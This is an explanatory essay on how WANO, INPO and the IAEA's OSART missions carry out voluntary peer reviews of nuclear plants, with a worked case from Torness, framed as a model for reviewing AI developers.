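# Invited safety reviews of nuclear power plants by WANO and the IAEA, and what they offer for reviewing AI developers

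## Why nuclear operators began to invite foreign reviewers

Most of the world's nuclear power plants periodically host a team of specialists from other countries, who watch the staff at work for two or three weeks and then tell the management where practice falls short. Their advice has no legal force, and they cannot fine the plant or shut it down. Two bodies organise most of these visits. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) belongs to the companies that run the plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation of governments based in Vienna, sends Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions. Both bodies describe their visits as peer reviews, in which people who do a job at one plant examine how others do it elsewhere.

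### What a regulator can check

A nuclear plant's operator is the company that runs it, usually an electric utility. The operator employs the control room crews, the maintenance staff and the plant manager, and has "full and formal responsibility" for safety, according to *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). The regulator is the national authority that licenses and inspects the plant and can order it to make changes or close. In the United States, this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

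Regulators deliberately keep some distance from the daily running of a plant. INSAG wanted their requirements to be clear but loose enough to leave operators some discretion, since a regulator that dictates every step starts to take over the operator's responsibility.

An inspector can establish that a procedure exists, that a technician signed the form, and that the shift supervisor passed the licensing examination. INSAG proposed different questions for judging a plant, such as whether people follow the procedure even when a quicker way is available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and whether colleagues and managers respect a careful worker. A plant could satisfy every inspector and still do badly on these questions. Answering them requires watching people work and talking to them, and it helps a great deal if the observer has done the same job.

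### Three Mile Island and the American institute

On 28 March 1979, a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Large volumes of cooling water escaped, and part of the reactor core melted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the operators' performance contributed heavily to the severity of the accident. The engineer Forrest Remick had warned before the accident that the operators' licensing examinations might not fully cover what mattered for running a plant safely.

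Analysts working for the utilities reconstructed the accident from instrument charts and computer records rather than people's memories. John Selby, head of the Michigan utility Consumers Power, reported their findings in an autumn 1979 talk, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*. They found that about two dozen factors had contributed, and that the reactor would not have been damaged if almost any one of them had been slightly different. The analysts thought it implausible that fixing a single factor would solve the problem, and they warned that trying to fix all of them by regulation could do harm because some remedies would interfere with others.

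President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* asked for strict standards from the regulator, but added that meeting them "does not guarantee safety". The industry would also have to "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations of how well each company managed its plants.

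The industry's leaders agreed, at least in public. In March 1980, William Lee of Duke Power admitted to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that "we had equated safety with compliance with regulation" (NRC meeting transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). He spoke as chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the review body that American utilities had just founded for themselves.

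It is a little unclear whether the Kemeny Commission or the utilities themselves prompted the creation of INPO. INPO's *Our history* page dates the institute's formal establishment to December 1979 and presents it as a response to the commission. But the commission's recommendations already referred to a "recently created" institute, and Lee traced the idea to April and May, within weeks of the accident. The utilities seem to have started before anyone told them to, though they must have expected that somebody soon would.

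In the *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, the industry's planners proposed about six evaluation teams of four to six people each, who would probably visit the plants every year. The teams would review management, operating practice, training, maintenance, radiation control, emergency preparedness and the quality of the company's internal audits. The planners estimated that the institute would need a total staff of 200 and cost $11 million a year. INPO was to help utilities improve without taking over their managers' responsibilities, and its officers preferred to speak of "benchmarks of excellence" where a regulator would have spoken of standards.

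INPO borrowed much of its expertise from utilities. When its president, the retired admiral Eugene Wilkinson, reported to the NRC, 11 of his 36 staff were utility employees on temporary assignment. He wanted every team to always include some borrowed staff, each preferably staying for a year or two. He argued that an engineer who had seen good and bad practices at many plants would return more useful to the company that lent him. WANO and the IAEA draw on working specialists from other plants in much the same way.

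INPO was an American body that reviewed American plants. Its planners wanted to exchange experience with operators abroad, and the Kemeny Commission had asked for an international network to report operating problems quickly to those affected, but neither idea involved foreign reviewers visiting plants.

### OSART came before Chernobyl

The IAEA created its international review programme, OSART, in 1982, four years before the Chernobyl accident. WANO began only after that accident. The IAEA connects OSART with the accident at Three Mile Island and with the several new plants that were then coming into operation. The first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983, and the IAEA described the mission in that year's annual report as the first of its kind. By the programme's fortieth anniversary, the IAEA had carried out 218 missions to 37 countries.

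An OSART mission compares practice at a plant with the IAEA's published safety standards. The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) state that a mission is "neither a regulatory inspection, nor an audit against national regulatory requirements". The reviewers read the plant's written policies and procedures, walk the site, observe work in progress and interview staff.

The programme sends a mission only when a member state requests one, so a plant could go unreviewed if its government did not ask. In World Nuclear News' *In Quotes*, Ingemar Engkvist, a former chief executive of WANO, said that Soviet stations had basically no oversight from the international community in the years before Chernobyl. He added that he was not blaming the accident on this.

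### Chernobyl and the idea of safety culture

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test after the crew had put it into a dangerously unstable condition. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a weak source because it is a consultancy's retelling, reports that later analysis found nobody had told the operating organisation what made this type of reactor so hazardous at low power. If that is right, better discipline in the control room would not have been enough, because the people there lacked knowledge that others had.

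INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the review meeting that followed the accident, and expanded on it in 1988. People in the industry adopted the term but used it loosely. In 1991 INSAG published a definition in *Safety Culture*, while acknowledging that there was no consensus on the meaning. It defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". This means the shared habits that determine how much weight people give to safety in their daily work.

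The definition leaves open who decides how much attention an issue warrants. INSAG also expected everyone in the business to read the description and reply that they already did all this. Because attitudes are intangible, the group proposed to judge them by tangible signs, such as whether senior managers visit the work site, whether staff report errors that had no consequences, and how many work orders are pending. It recommended that experts from outside the organisation help with these judgements, and it wanted reviews not to look like a hunt for people to punish.

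The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) later sorted organisations into three stages of development. At the lowest stage, a company treats safety as a demand imposed by governments and regulators, and has little awareness of how attitudes and behaviour affect it. This is close to what Lee had confessed to in 1980. At the middle stage, good safety performance becomes one of the company's own goals, and at the highest, the company assumes that it can always do better. A company may show features of several stages at once, which is one reason a reviewer must do more than assign it a stage.

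### The operators form their own association

The world's nuclear operators founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. The Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing* cited organisers as saying that nearly all of the 150 authorities then running nuclear plants, from 31 countries, had gathered to sign its charter. Lord Marshall, chairman of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, told the meeting that "it is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". WANO set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a small coordinating office in London.

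WANO at first focused mainly on sharing information among plants. *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1989) listed its aims as faster exchange of information, a shared database, and direct contact between the staff of different plants. Engkvist likewise recalled that sharing news of events came first and peer reviews later. The first peer review took place at the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. WANO could draw on INPO for these reviews, since it patterned many of its programmes on INPO's, as World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* recounts. Membership is voluntary, but by 2019 every commercial nuclear plant in the world belonged, according to *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development*, a talk by WANO's chairman, Tom Mitchell.

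### Why one plant's accident is everyone's problem

Since 1979, operators have given much the same reason for lending their best engineers to competitors and letting competitors' engineers look for their faults. A serious accident anywhere puts every nuclear company at risk, because the public and its politicians do not draw fine distinctions between them. Selby said after Three Mile Island that nuclear power itself was "on trial, probably for its life". Lee told the regulator that American utilities now understood that they depended on one another across the nation. In its own history, WANO applies this reasoning to the whole world, writing that Chernobyl ended the illusion that an operator could work within the confines of its own company or country.

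Engkvist describes this by calling operators "hostages of each other". Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* traces the phrase to the title of a 1994 book by Joseph Rees about the American industry after Three Mile Island. As an example, Engkvist cited a utility whose German and Swedish reactors he had helped to manage. The utility was about to sign contracts to extend the lives of its German units when the Fukushima accident happened in Japan in 2011. Its plans changed overnight, even though nothing had gone wrong at the German plants.

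If an accident at the world's worst nuclear plant can put even the best-run utility out of business, that utility has a commercial reason to care how the worst plant is run. Sending a few engineers there for some weeks costs little compared with losing the business. Utilities were used to working alone, and one with a good safety record could once regard a badly run plant on another continent as somebody else's misfortune.

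This argument is incomplete, however, because every operator gains when the others are careful, even if it contributes nothing itself. Shared fate therefore gives a company a stronger interest in reviews taking place than in submitting to one. INPO's founders evidently did not rely on goodwill alone, since they expected to make participation a condition of a new insurance scheme. The problem persists. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups in the United States are balking at joining INPO.

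A less flattering account, given in The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, is that the industry organised itself after 1979 to head off heavier government action, at a time when the NRC was hiring inspectors by the dozen. The industry's own statements lend this some support. Selby said that regulation was "subordinate in its effect on real safety" to what the utilities did for themselves, and the organisers of the Moscow meeting hoped to improve the industry's public image as well as to prevent accidents. The two accounts are compatible, because an operator who fears the next accident also fears the laws that would follow it. Evidence that the self-policing was mostly for show would count against it, but according to Camacho, the current chair of the NRC, Ho Nieh, told a reporter that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". His judgement concerns the American institute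 and does not automatically extend to WANO or the IAEA.

### WANO and OSART side by side

Both international programmes send specialists to the plant to take notes, but they are accountable to different people. The table draws on Mitchell and World Nuclear News for WANO and on the IAEA's guidelines for OSART.

| | WANO peer review | OSART mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the programme | The companies that operate or own nuclear plants, as WANO's members | The IAEA, on behalf of its member states |
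| Who asks for the review | The operator, as a member of WANO | The operator, through its national regulator or another government body |
| Yardstick | Best practice in the industry | IAEA safety standards |
| Who reads the result | The operator and WANO, in confidence | The operator, the regulator and the host government |

For a plant manager, the most important difference between the two reviews is who learns the findings. Engkvist defended WANO's secrecy by arguing that plants will discuss their weaknesses openly only if neither the public nor the regulator is listening. The IAEA says one purpose of an OSART mission is to give the regulator and the government an independent assessment, so the plant's manager knows from the start that the regulator that licenses the plant will learn what the reviewers found.

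## Who asks for a review, who comes, and how the plant prepares

A plant's operator requests an OSART mission by letter 18 to 24 months before the proposed visit. Under the IAEA's 2022 guidelines, the operator sends the letter through the national regulator or another government body to the IAEA's deputy director general in charge of nuclear safety. The letter names the plant, a contact person and a preferred period, and may propose what the team should look at.

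The plant's staff therefore know about the review more than a year ahead, and the IAEA expects them to spend that time preparing. Reviewers may then see the plant running better than it usually does, depending on what the staff do in those months and how much of the visit they control.

### The preparatory meeting

The IAEA appoints a team leader and a deputy from its own staff. They check the date with other review organisations so that two teams do not arrive at once. Then, 12 to 18 months before the mission, they meet the plant's senior managers on site for three days to settle the scope, logistics and financial arrangements.

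The two leaders spend much of the meeting teaching. They explain the method in detail and run practical exercises on site, so that the plant's staff learn to observe work and write up a weakness as the reviewers will. The IAEA also offers the plant a chance to send someone on a mission elsewhere before its own review.

The guidelines list 14 areas that a team can review. Ten of them make up the core:

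- leadership and management for safety
- training and qualification
- operations
- maintenance
- technical support
- learning from operating experience
- radiation protection
- chemistry
- emergency preparedness
- accident management

Three more areas apply at particular stages of a plant's life: commissioning, operation beyond the planned lifetime, and the period before decommissioning. The last area is the plant's use of probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are to end in an accident. The review doesn't cover security, but reviewers tell the management about any security problem they notice.

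It is unclear how much of this list a host can refuse. The IAEA says it can tailor the areas to the host's needs, but also that the ten core areas interact so closely that a comprehensive assessment requires all of them. This probably means that a host can add areas and shift the emphasis, but would have trouble excluding a core area such as maintenance.

### The plant examines itself first

Before the team comes, the plant assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. Its staff use the same working-note outlines that the reviewers will later fill in. For each area, they write three or four pages on how the plant meets each expectation, and they list where it does not. They explain what the plant is doing about each gap, including the budget, staffing and any equipment it has to buy.

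The plant can also declare a gap as a "self-identified issue". To do so, its staff write the gap up as a reviewer would. They state the underlying problem in general terms, support it with facts, describe the consequence for safety, analyse the causes and attach an action plan. They also grade it as a recommendation (the plant "should" act) or a suggestion (the plant "should consider" acting).

The reviewers form their own opinion of the problem and the plan during the mission, and they use the label only if they agree that the issue is valid and that the plant is making a reasonable effort to address it. The label gives managers some reason to volunteer bad news, because it shows in the final report that the plant found the problem before the reviewers did. A manager who volunteers a problem also gets to describe it first, perhaps more narrowly than an outsider would.

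All this goes into an advance information package, which the plant sends at least a month before the mission. The package is in English, the working language of the missions. It covers the organisation chart, the main safety systems, staff turnover, radiation doses, temporary modifications to equipment, and the events the plant had to report. The IAEA wants it compiled from existing documents with little editing, and says many plants later use it to train new employees. The package also includes the host's first draft of a detailed review schedule for each area.

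### The reviewers and their hosts

The team leader starts recruiting after the preparatory meeting. According to a short IAEA guide for prospective hosts, a team can have up to 16 experts, depending on the areas under review, and its members change with every mission. Two of the experts review operations. Team members come from nuclear operators and technical support organisations. Each must have worked in the nuclear field for at least ten years and held a supervisory or managerial post in the area they review for at least five.

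The team may not include anyone from the host country or anyone with a conflict of interest. The guidelines give no reason for the nationality rule, but it probably exists because a reviewer who might later apply for a job at the plant, or who meets its manager at every national conference, has a motive to be gentle. The drawback is that the team may not speak the local language or know the country's usual practices, and has to rely on interpreters and on explanations from the host.

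Up to three observers also come, mostly from plants that may soon host a mission. They mainly watch and look for practices worth adopting. They may help with the review, and the team leader can ask a suitably experienced observer to take over an area if its reviewer falls ill.

The plant also assigns staff to the review. Each reviewer works with a counterpart from the plant, who stays available throughout the visit and takes responsibility for the issues found in the reviewer's area. The plant also appoints a "host plant peer", who knows the organisation well, acts as liaison and has no other duties during the mission. The team invites the peer to its meeting at the end of each working day, where the reviewers share their main concerns. The peer can point out misunderstandings and direct the reviewers to whoever knows the answer.

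This arrangement would be strange in an inspection, because an employee of the plant hears the criticisms while the reviewers are still forming them. The argument for it is that foreign reviewers with two and a half weeks on site will make some mistakes, and one plainly wrong finding gives a defensive manager an excuse to dismiss the sound ones. The worries are that reviewers may speak less freely in front of this employee, and that the plant may learn in the evening what to tidy up by the morning. The IAEA responds by having the team and the plant's staff check the facts together, while keeping the team solely responsible for the conclusions.

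WANO has a similar role, the host interface representative. This person is a full-time member of the review team, according to WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline that one of its industry working groups wrote for operators of new reactors. The representative is supposed to challenge the other members "without defensiveness", both inside and outside meetings.

### WANO's four-year cycle

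WANO publishes less about the rules for its ordinary reviews than the IAEA does. According to WANO's membership page, a team of WANO staff and industry experts visits each member every four years. In a 2018 account of its programmes in Nuclear Plant Journal, WANO describes hosting this review as an obligation and says a follow-up takes place after two years. WANO raised the frequency of reviews after the 2011 accident at Fukushima. Its earlier long-term goal, according to an undated IAEA page, was to review each reactor every six years, with some kind of outside review encouraged every three.

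WANO also reviews company headquarters, because decisions made there affect safety at every plant the company runs. It requires a corporate review every six years, covering governance, oversight and monitoring, human resources and communications. By 2018 every member had hosted at least one. The IAEA added a similar service in 2013 (IAEA, *Corporate OSART Guidelines*, 2022), but a state has to ask for it.

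A review by another organisation can count towards a WANO member's four-year obligation if it passes WANO's test of quality. WANO has been working out which reviews by INPO, the IAEA and JANSI, the Japanese industry's safety institute, it can treat as equivalent to its own.

WANO kept its four-year interval in a recent overhaul, although some members had come to find it too long. *Global Nuclear Safety Group WANO Rolls Out New Service* (Dalton, 2025), published by the nuclear news agency NucNet, quoted WANO's outgoing chairman, Tom Mitchell, as saying that members had asked for more frequent feedback. Mitchell's successor, José Gago, said that WANO would still fully assess each plant every four years "because we cannot do it other way". *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) reported that the visits were still on that schedule in February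 2026.

Between visits, WANO now collects data every quarter on about 60 indicators, such as whether a plant's maintenance backlog is growing. By the end of 2025, the system covered more than 400 reactors. WANO chose the indicators by searching more than 1,000 past review reports, partly with machine learning, for signs that had come before serious performance problems, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. WANO staff discuss each plant's results among themselves and then with the plant's executives. The level of support each plant then receives depends on its performance, according to WANO's *Overview of services*.

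### Reviews before a new reactor starts

WANO gives new reactors a pre-startup review, usually one or two months before workers first load nuclear fuel. By then the plant has completed its hot functional tests, which run the systems at working temperature and pressure without fuel. The utility's chief executive requests the review 18 to 24 months ahead in a letter to the director of a WANO regional centre, though WANO's guideline lists the review as a membership obligation, with the date to be agreed with the utility. The IAEA offers a pre-operational OSART mission, usually within six months of first fuel loading, if the state requests one. When a reactor has both, WANO may narrow its own review based on the IAEA's report if the regional director approves.

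WANO's reviewers can begin well before the main visit. They watch the future control room crews handle events on a simulator, and they may visit individual departments during testing. In an interview in EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017), WANO's then chief executive, Peter Prozesky, said WANO "will require remediation" of any shortcomings before the first fuel loading or startup. The 2025 guideline is a little softer, saying the plant "should" correct safety-significant gaps before the reactor first approaches criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

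The working group wrote the guideline because existing instructions were for reviewers, not plant managers. It recommends setting up a preparation team about 18 months ahead, partly to keep departments working on the review when they are under pressure from the construction schedule. Two or three people assess each area, and one of them must be qualified to lead a self-assessment. The head of each area then appears before a readiness board (also called a "management challenge session"). The preparation team tracks whether the plant is closing the gaps it has found.

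The stated aim of this work is for the reviewers to find no safety-significant gaps, meaning gaps that would discernibly threaten nuclear safety if they remained when fuel was loaded or the reactor first started. A plant can reach that result by fixing its problems or by presenting itself better. The guideline is plainly meant to get problems fixed. It calls for highly critical self-assessments, and if one reveals a safety-significant gap, managers are to promptly send in a team of experts to find the causes and correct it.

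It also tells plants to study the findings from earlier reviews at other new reactors, to avoid "known areas for improvements". This is sensible and probably removes the faults that reviewers usually find, but it does less about faults that no reviewer has yet recorded.

### How voluntary is the invitation?

An OSART team comes only if a state invites it. Even when a follow-up visit shows poor progress on many of the findings, the IAEA can only recommend that the state invite a team again.

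The state chooses to request an OSART mission, but the plant manager may not have agreed to it freely. The request passes through a regulator or a ministry, and either could have suggested the mission to a manager who found it hard to refuse.

With WANO, a company volunteers earlier, when it joins, as every commercial operator has done. After that, the host can negotiate the date, but declining the review would break a commitment to every other operator. The chief executive's letter before a pre-startup review therefore serves more to schedule the review than to request it.

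This difference affects which plants get reviewed. If reviews happen only on request, confident plants will probably ask more readily than troubled ones, and the plants most in need of a review may never have one. WANO's membership rule largely deals with this problem. A second problem, which the rule does not address, is that hosts under both programmes know exactly when the reviewers are coming.

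### What a year's notice does to a review

A manager who mainly wants a flattering report can propose a quiet period for the visit, avoiding, for example, a refuelling shutdown, when many contractors are on site. He can also clear the maintenance backlog with overtime, choose articulate counterparts and rehearse the staff, who already know how reviewers write up a weakness. If the reviewers then praise the plant, it is unclear how much that praise should count.

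One reply is that preparation is a large part of a review's purpose. The first objective the IAEA lists for a mission is to let the host assess itself and find its own problems. If a plant repairs a pump it had neglected for two years because reviewers are coming, the pump works, whatever the manager's motives were. On this view, a surprise visit would give reviewers a more candid picture, but the plant would miss out on a year of useful repairs.

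I think this reply is right about pumps and procedures, which stay in place after the team leaves. It is weaker for habits, because a supervisor can walk the site every day for three weeks and then stop. Peer reviewers are there to judge habits, since a regulator can check the pumps.

The IAEA also tries to limit how much a host can stage. Under its code of conduct, reviewers should insist on a normal work schedule during the visit, check independently what the host tells them, and not back down when a counterpart becomes defensive. They may also observe the plant on weekends and during "backshifts", the evening and night shifts when fewer managers are around. But the typical timetable in the IAEA's guidelines leaves little room for this unless the team makes a point of it. Weekends are for rest, team discussion and drafting, and on working days the reviewers start comparing notes with their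 counterparts at four in the afternoon.

Records are harder to stage than behaviour. The advance package describes the plant's analyses of reportable events over the previous three years, a period that begins before the operator sent its request. WANO's quarterly data should also help, because they would show a backlog that shrinks just before each visit and grows again afterwards. But both kinds of record come from the plant itself, and neither will include an event that nobody reported.

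The IAEA could give less notice. Some delay is unavoidable, because foreign reviewers need site access and time to read the package, and their employers have to release them. But the team leader does not begin recruiting until after the preparatory meeting, so much of the lead time exists for the host's benefit. With less notice, the plant would assess itself less thoroughly, but the reviewers would see it closer to how it normally runs.

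Advance notice makes a bad result more informative than a good one. A weakness that reviewers still find after a year of preparation is probably real and persistent, since the plant either failed to see it or could not fix it in time. A clean result is weaker evidence that a plant is well run, because the plant may only have prepared well for the visit.

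## How reviewers turn observations into findings

An OSART team spends two and a half weeks at the plant, but only nine days reviewing the individual areas. In the IAEA's typical timetable, the mission opens on a Monday morning with a meeting between the team, the plant's senior managers and the regulator. That afternoon, the reviewers tour the plant in several groups to form a first impression. They spend the rest of that week and all of the next in their own areas, and most of the third week writing.

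The reviewers meet their counterparts at four o'clock each day to try to agree on the facts and settle the next day's plan. The team meeting follows at five, and in the evening the reviewers enter their notes in the outline for their area.

On the Sunday between the first and second weeks, the team discusses which problems seem to be emerging, and the reviewers can test these suspicions in the second week. The IAEA advises them to watch work as early as possible, because what they see in the first few days guides the rest of the mission. This is efficient, but a problem that nobody notices in the first week is probably much less likely to reach the report.

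### Watching, reading and asking

The IAEA prioritizes watching people work over reading documents and interviewing staff. It tells reviewers to prefer jobs that matter to safety, need a written procedure, and require several departments to cooperate. Reviewers read the procedure beforehand and start watching while the staff are still gathering tools and tagging the equipment they have isolated. Several half-hour visits spread over a day can reveal more than one three-hour visit. Reviewers write down the time of everything they see so they can match their notes with those of colleagues elsewhere in the plant. They also ask themselves small questions, such as why a wrench is painted red or how many managers they have seen.

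Reviewers intervene only if people or equipment are in immediate danger. Leaving other problems alone can show whether staff find and fix them. IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team Mission to Torness Nuclear Power Station* (2018) describes a plant tour on which reviewers noticed a lock and chain in an area where staff are supposed to keep loose objects away from the equipment. Over the following week, no field operator identified and fixed the problem.

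People tend to work more carefully when a reviewer is watching. Reviewers explain that they aren't there to criticise anyone personally, which may relax the staff but won't make them forget they are being watched. A technician who knows that a shortcut is forbidden will avoid it while being observed, but one who thinks it is the normal way to do the job will carry on using it. Observation should therefore be good at finding bad habits that staff have come to regard as normal, but poor at finding those they know to be wrong.

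Reviewers read documents, which stay the same whether or not a reviewer is in the room. They look for contradictory records, missing instructions, overdue repairs, and investigations that identify a technician's mistake but not what in the organisation led to it. At Torness, reviewers compared the station's performance indicators with the underlying numbers. The station had 56 oil leaks against a target of 30, yet the indicator was green, so a manager who looked only at the colours would have seen no problem. The indicator for control room alarms was also green, although faulty equipment was causing 32 of them.

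Interviews need the most care of the three methods. The reviewer arranges them through the counterpart, usually a day ahead, so people inside the plant know who has spoken to the reviewer. The IAEA warns that this may make interviewees cautious or anxious, and that reviewers should interpret their answers carefully. It tells reviewers not to record names, to ask several people the most important questions, and to treat what they hear as information about the organisation.

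Reviewers also tell interviewees that they are not collecting personal opinions or complaints. This keeps the conversation calm, but it discourages some of the testimony a review of safety culture most needs. An operator who believes his supervisor punishes people for reporting faults may not tell a foreign reviewer, because that would be both an opinion and a complaint. A reviewer who asks five operators how they report faults may still notice that all five hesitate, but he must then turn their hesitation into a fact that the plant will accept.

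### From facts to a finding

The IAEA defines a fact as something that can be shown to have happened or to exist. Reviewers write facts down in short, impersonal sentences and check them with their counterpart at the plant. They then group similar facts and look for what they have in common. The resulting finding has much the same parts as an issue that a plant identifies itself. One sentence states the underlying weakness, or "fundamental overall problem", and another states the consequence for safety.

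The reviewer begins the recommendation or suggestion by restating the problem as a goal. For example, if staff do not report minor defects, the plant should ensure that they do. The reviewer leaves the method to the managers, who know the plant better and remain responsible for it. Finally, the reviewer cites the paragraphs of the IAEA safety standards on which the finding is based.

The team uses a checklist to test the draft. The problem must not be worded so that it assumes a particular solution. "The plant has no database for tracking tools" would fail, because it assumes that a database is the answer. At least one of the supporting facts must concern what people or equipment did, so a finding can't rest entirely on defects in the paperwork. The plant must also be able to solve the problem, and someone outside the team must be able to understand it.

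In practice, it is less clear that the team alone is responsible for the conclusions, because the team and the host must both agree to the technical notes, which contain the draft findings.

Seeking the host's agreement has a drawback, because some kinds of evidence are much easier to agree on than others. A gauge reading or an unsigned form is hard to dispute. But if three maintenance workers say privately that they are afraid to stop a job, the counterpart may sincerely deny it, and a reviewer who presses the point could reveal who they are. Reports will therefore tend to contain more about physical defects such as oil leaks than about workers' fear, even if fear is the bigger problem at the plant.

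### What can ground a finding

Reviewers can base a finding only on an IAEA safety standard or one of a few listed International Labour Office publications on labour safety. The team and the host go through the list at the preparatory meeting. Reviewers may mention other texts to their counterparts, including INSAG's reports and the IAEA's technical documents, but not as the basis for a finding. This rule applies even to INSAG's 1991 report, which defined safety culture. Reviewers also can't base a finding on the fact that their own plant does the job better.

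The rule protects the host from visitors who mistake the habits of their own plant for safety. It also means that a reviewer cannot formally make a danger a finding if no standard covers it. This matters less when the standards are broad, and some are very broad. One requires everyone from senior managers downwards to foster a strong safety culture, and another requires operating policies that give safety the highest priority. A determined reviewer could cite one of these for almost any weakness in people's behaviour. Doubts about the hazards that a plant was built to withstand are harder to link to a standard, because reviewers mainly judge plants against one on commissioning and operation.

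Under the IAEA's definitions, a recommendation addresses inadequate conformance with the standards. A suggestion is "not directly related to inadequate conformance", yet it too must cite a standard, probably because a standard can show that a subject matters for safety even where the plant does not clearly fall short of the standard. This leaves the team some freedom in choosing between the two grades, and a manager will usually prefer to receive a suggestion.

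Points too minor for either grade can appear in the report as "encouragements". A good practice must be new, of proven benefit and usable at other plants, and it must not contradict any of the findings. The host usually points out good practices to the team, so the number in a report partly reflects how well the plant presents its own work.

The reviewer for leadership and management compiles the evidence on safety culture by looking for patterns in what the whole team has found. An OSART team considers only behaviour and other things it can observe, and the values that people profess or appear to hold. The IAEA says a full assessment, which it offers as an addition to the mission, needs more kinds of data and a deeper cultural analysis. An ordinary OSART report that raises no concern about safety culture is therefore weak evidence that the culture is good.

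### The procedures at Torness

EDF Energy, a French-owned company, runs two gas-cooled reactors at Torness on the Scottish coast. An OSART team from ten countries visited in January and February 2018. It followed an earlier edition of the guidelines, but its findings have the structure described above. The team reported 19 issues, which led to 4 recommendations and 15 suggestions, and recorded 8 good practices.

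The reviewers gave 11 facts to support a recommendation on operating procedures, the written instructions that staff follow when they test or run equipment. One fact came from a test of valves in the secondary shutdown system, which can stop the reactor by injecting nitrogen if the control rods fail. The procedure required the engineer to check that the gauges showed a pressure of 7.5 bar, but they showed between 5.5 and 6.0 bar. The engineer ticked "OK" at two steps, and the colleague assigned to check his work did not object.

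The procedure was also doubtful. The tank supplying the nitrogen held only 7.2 bar, so the gauges could hardly have reached 7.5 bar, and the procedure did not tell anyone to check the tank first. The finding leaves open whether the pressure was too low or the number in the procedure was wrong. Either way, two people confirmed a reading that the gauges did not show. They probably did this in front of a reviewer, which suggests they did not think of it as misconduct.

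Another fact came from an unplanned event. On 29 January, a week into the mission, a reactor tripped, meaning that it shut down automatically or on an operator's command. Field operators should then have used two written instructions to confirm the state of the equipment. The reviewers found no evidence in the station log or the control room documents that anyone had done so, though the operators may have made the checks from memory.

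The other facts were more ordinary. Two engineers carried out a test that required three people. Someone had labelled a pump's buttons "ON" and "OFF" by hand, but they were "START" and "STOP" in the procedure. One control room had been using a temporary instruction since 2010.

From these, the IAEA's team built the following finding:

| Part of the finding | What the team wrote, in substance |
|---|---|
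| Fundamental overall problem | The quality of the procedures, and the consistency with which staff use them, do not always ensure safe operation |
| Safety consequence | Without good procedures and rigorous use of them, safe and reliable operation could suffer |
| Recommendation | The station should improve the quality of its procedures and the consistency of their use |
| Basis in the standards | A requirement on operating procedures, with two supporting paragraphs, one of which demands strict adherence to them |

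The finding loses much of the detail in the facts. The sentence on safety consequences mostly restates the problem and leaves out what could happen if the nitrogen pressure were too low when the operators needed it. The problem also combines two faults, poor procedures and careless use of them, which may need different remedies, since correcting a wrong number in a procedure does not change an engineer's habit of ticking boxes.

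The finding is worded generally so that the managers have to ask how many more defects there are. If the team had only listed the 11 defects, the station could have corrected them and declared the matter closed, while the same faults remained in hundreds of other procedures. The report still gives the 11 as examples, so the managers can see what prompted the criticism.

### The station's response

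The station's managers thought that less experienced staff had trouble identifying and correcting faulty procedures, and that poor documents made their mistakes more likely. According to the IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team Mission to Torness Nuclear Power Station* (2019), which covers the follow-up visit, the managers identified the 20 areas of the plant where an error in a document would be most dangerous and reviewed 150 procedures from those areas. As part of the review, they watched work in the field, examined the briefings staff receive before a job, and looked for missing labels. The station also arranged training for procedure writers and introduced a format that makes warnings and critical steps easier to see.

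Discussions with operators showed that some thought changing a procedure took a month, when a minor change could take as little as a day. This may help explain why people worked around faulty instructions instead of getting them corrected.

The follow-up team concluded in September 2019 that the station had fully resolved the issue. BEIS, the British government department then responsible for energy, reported that the station had fully resolved 11 of the 19 findings and was making satisfactory progress on the other eight. One of these eight was about field operators overlooking minor defects, and the follow-up team again found oil leaks that nobody had reported.

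Much of the station's evidence of success on procedures was about the documents themselves. It had reviewed all 150, improved its labels and was processing more changes than before, which it called a "surrogate indicator" of a change in culture. This is good evidence that the procedures improved, but weaker evidence that an engineer would now refuse to tick "OK" beside a wrong reading.

The improvement may not have lasted. Inspectors from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, later reported that staff did not fully comply with internal rules on controlling procedures, and that information was missing from a sample of test records. The inspection appears to have been at Torness in 2021. If so, similar weaknesses had persisted or returned within about two years of the IAEA team closing the finding.

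### How WANO's method differs

WANO's reviewers also watch work, collect facts and check them with the host every day. But they judge the plant by WANO's own "performance objectives and criteria", which describe excellent performance rather than the minimum required. A plant could therefore meet every IAEA standard and still get a poor mark for a job that the best plants do better. WANO calls the weaknesses it records "areas for improvement" and the practices worth copying "strengths".

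Reviewers watch control room crews respond to simulated emergencies, both at operating plants and before a new reactor starts. Serious events are so rare that reviewers would otherwise have little chance of seeing how a crew handles one. The crew knows it is being watched, but a difficult scenario probably leaves it less attention for making a good impression.

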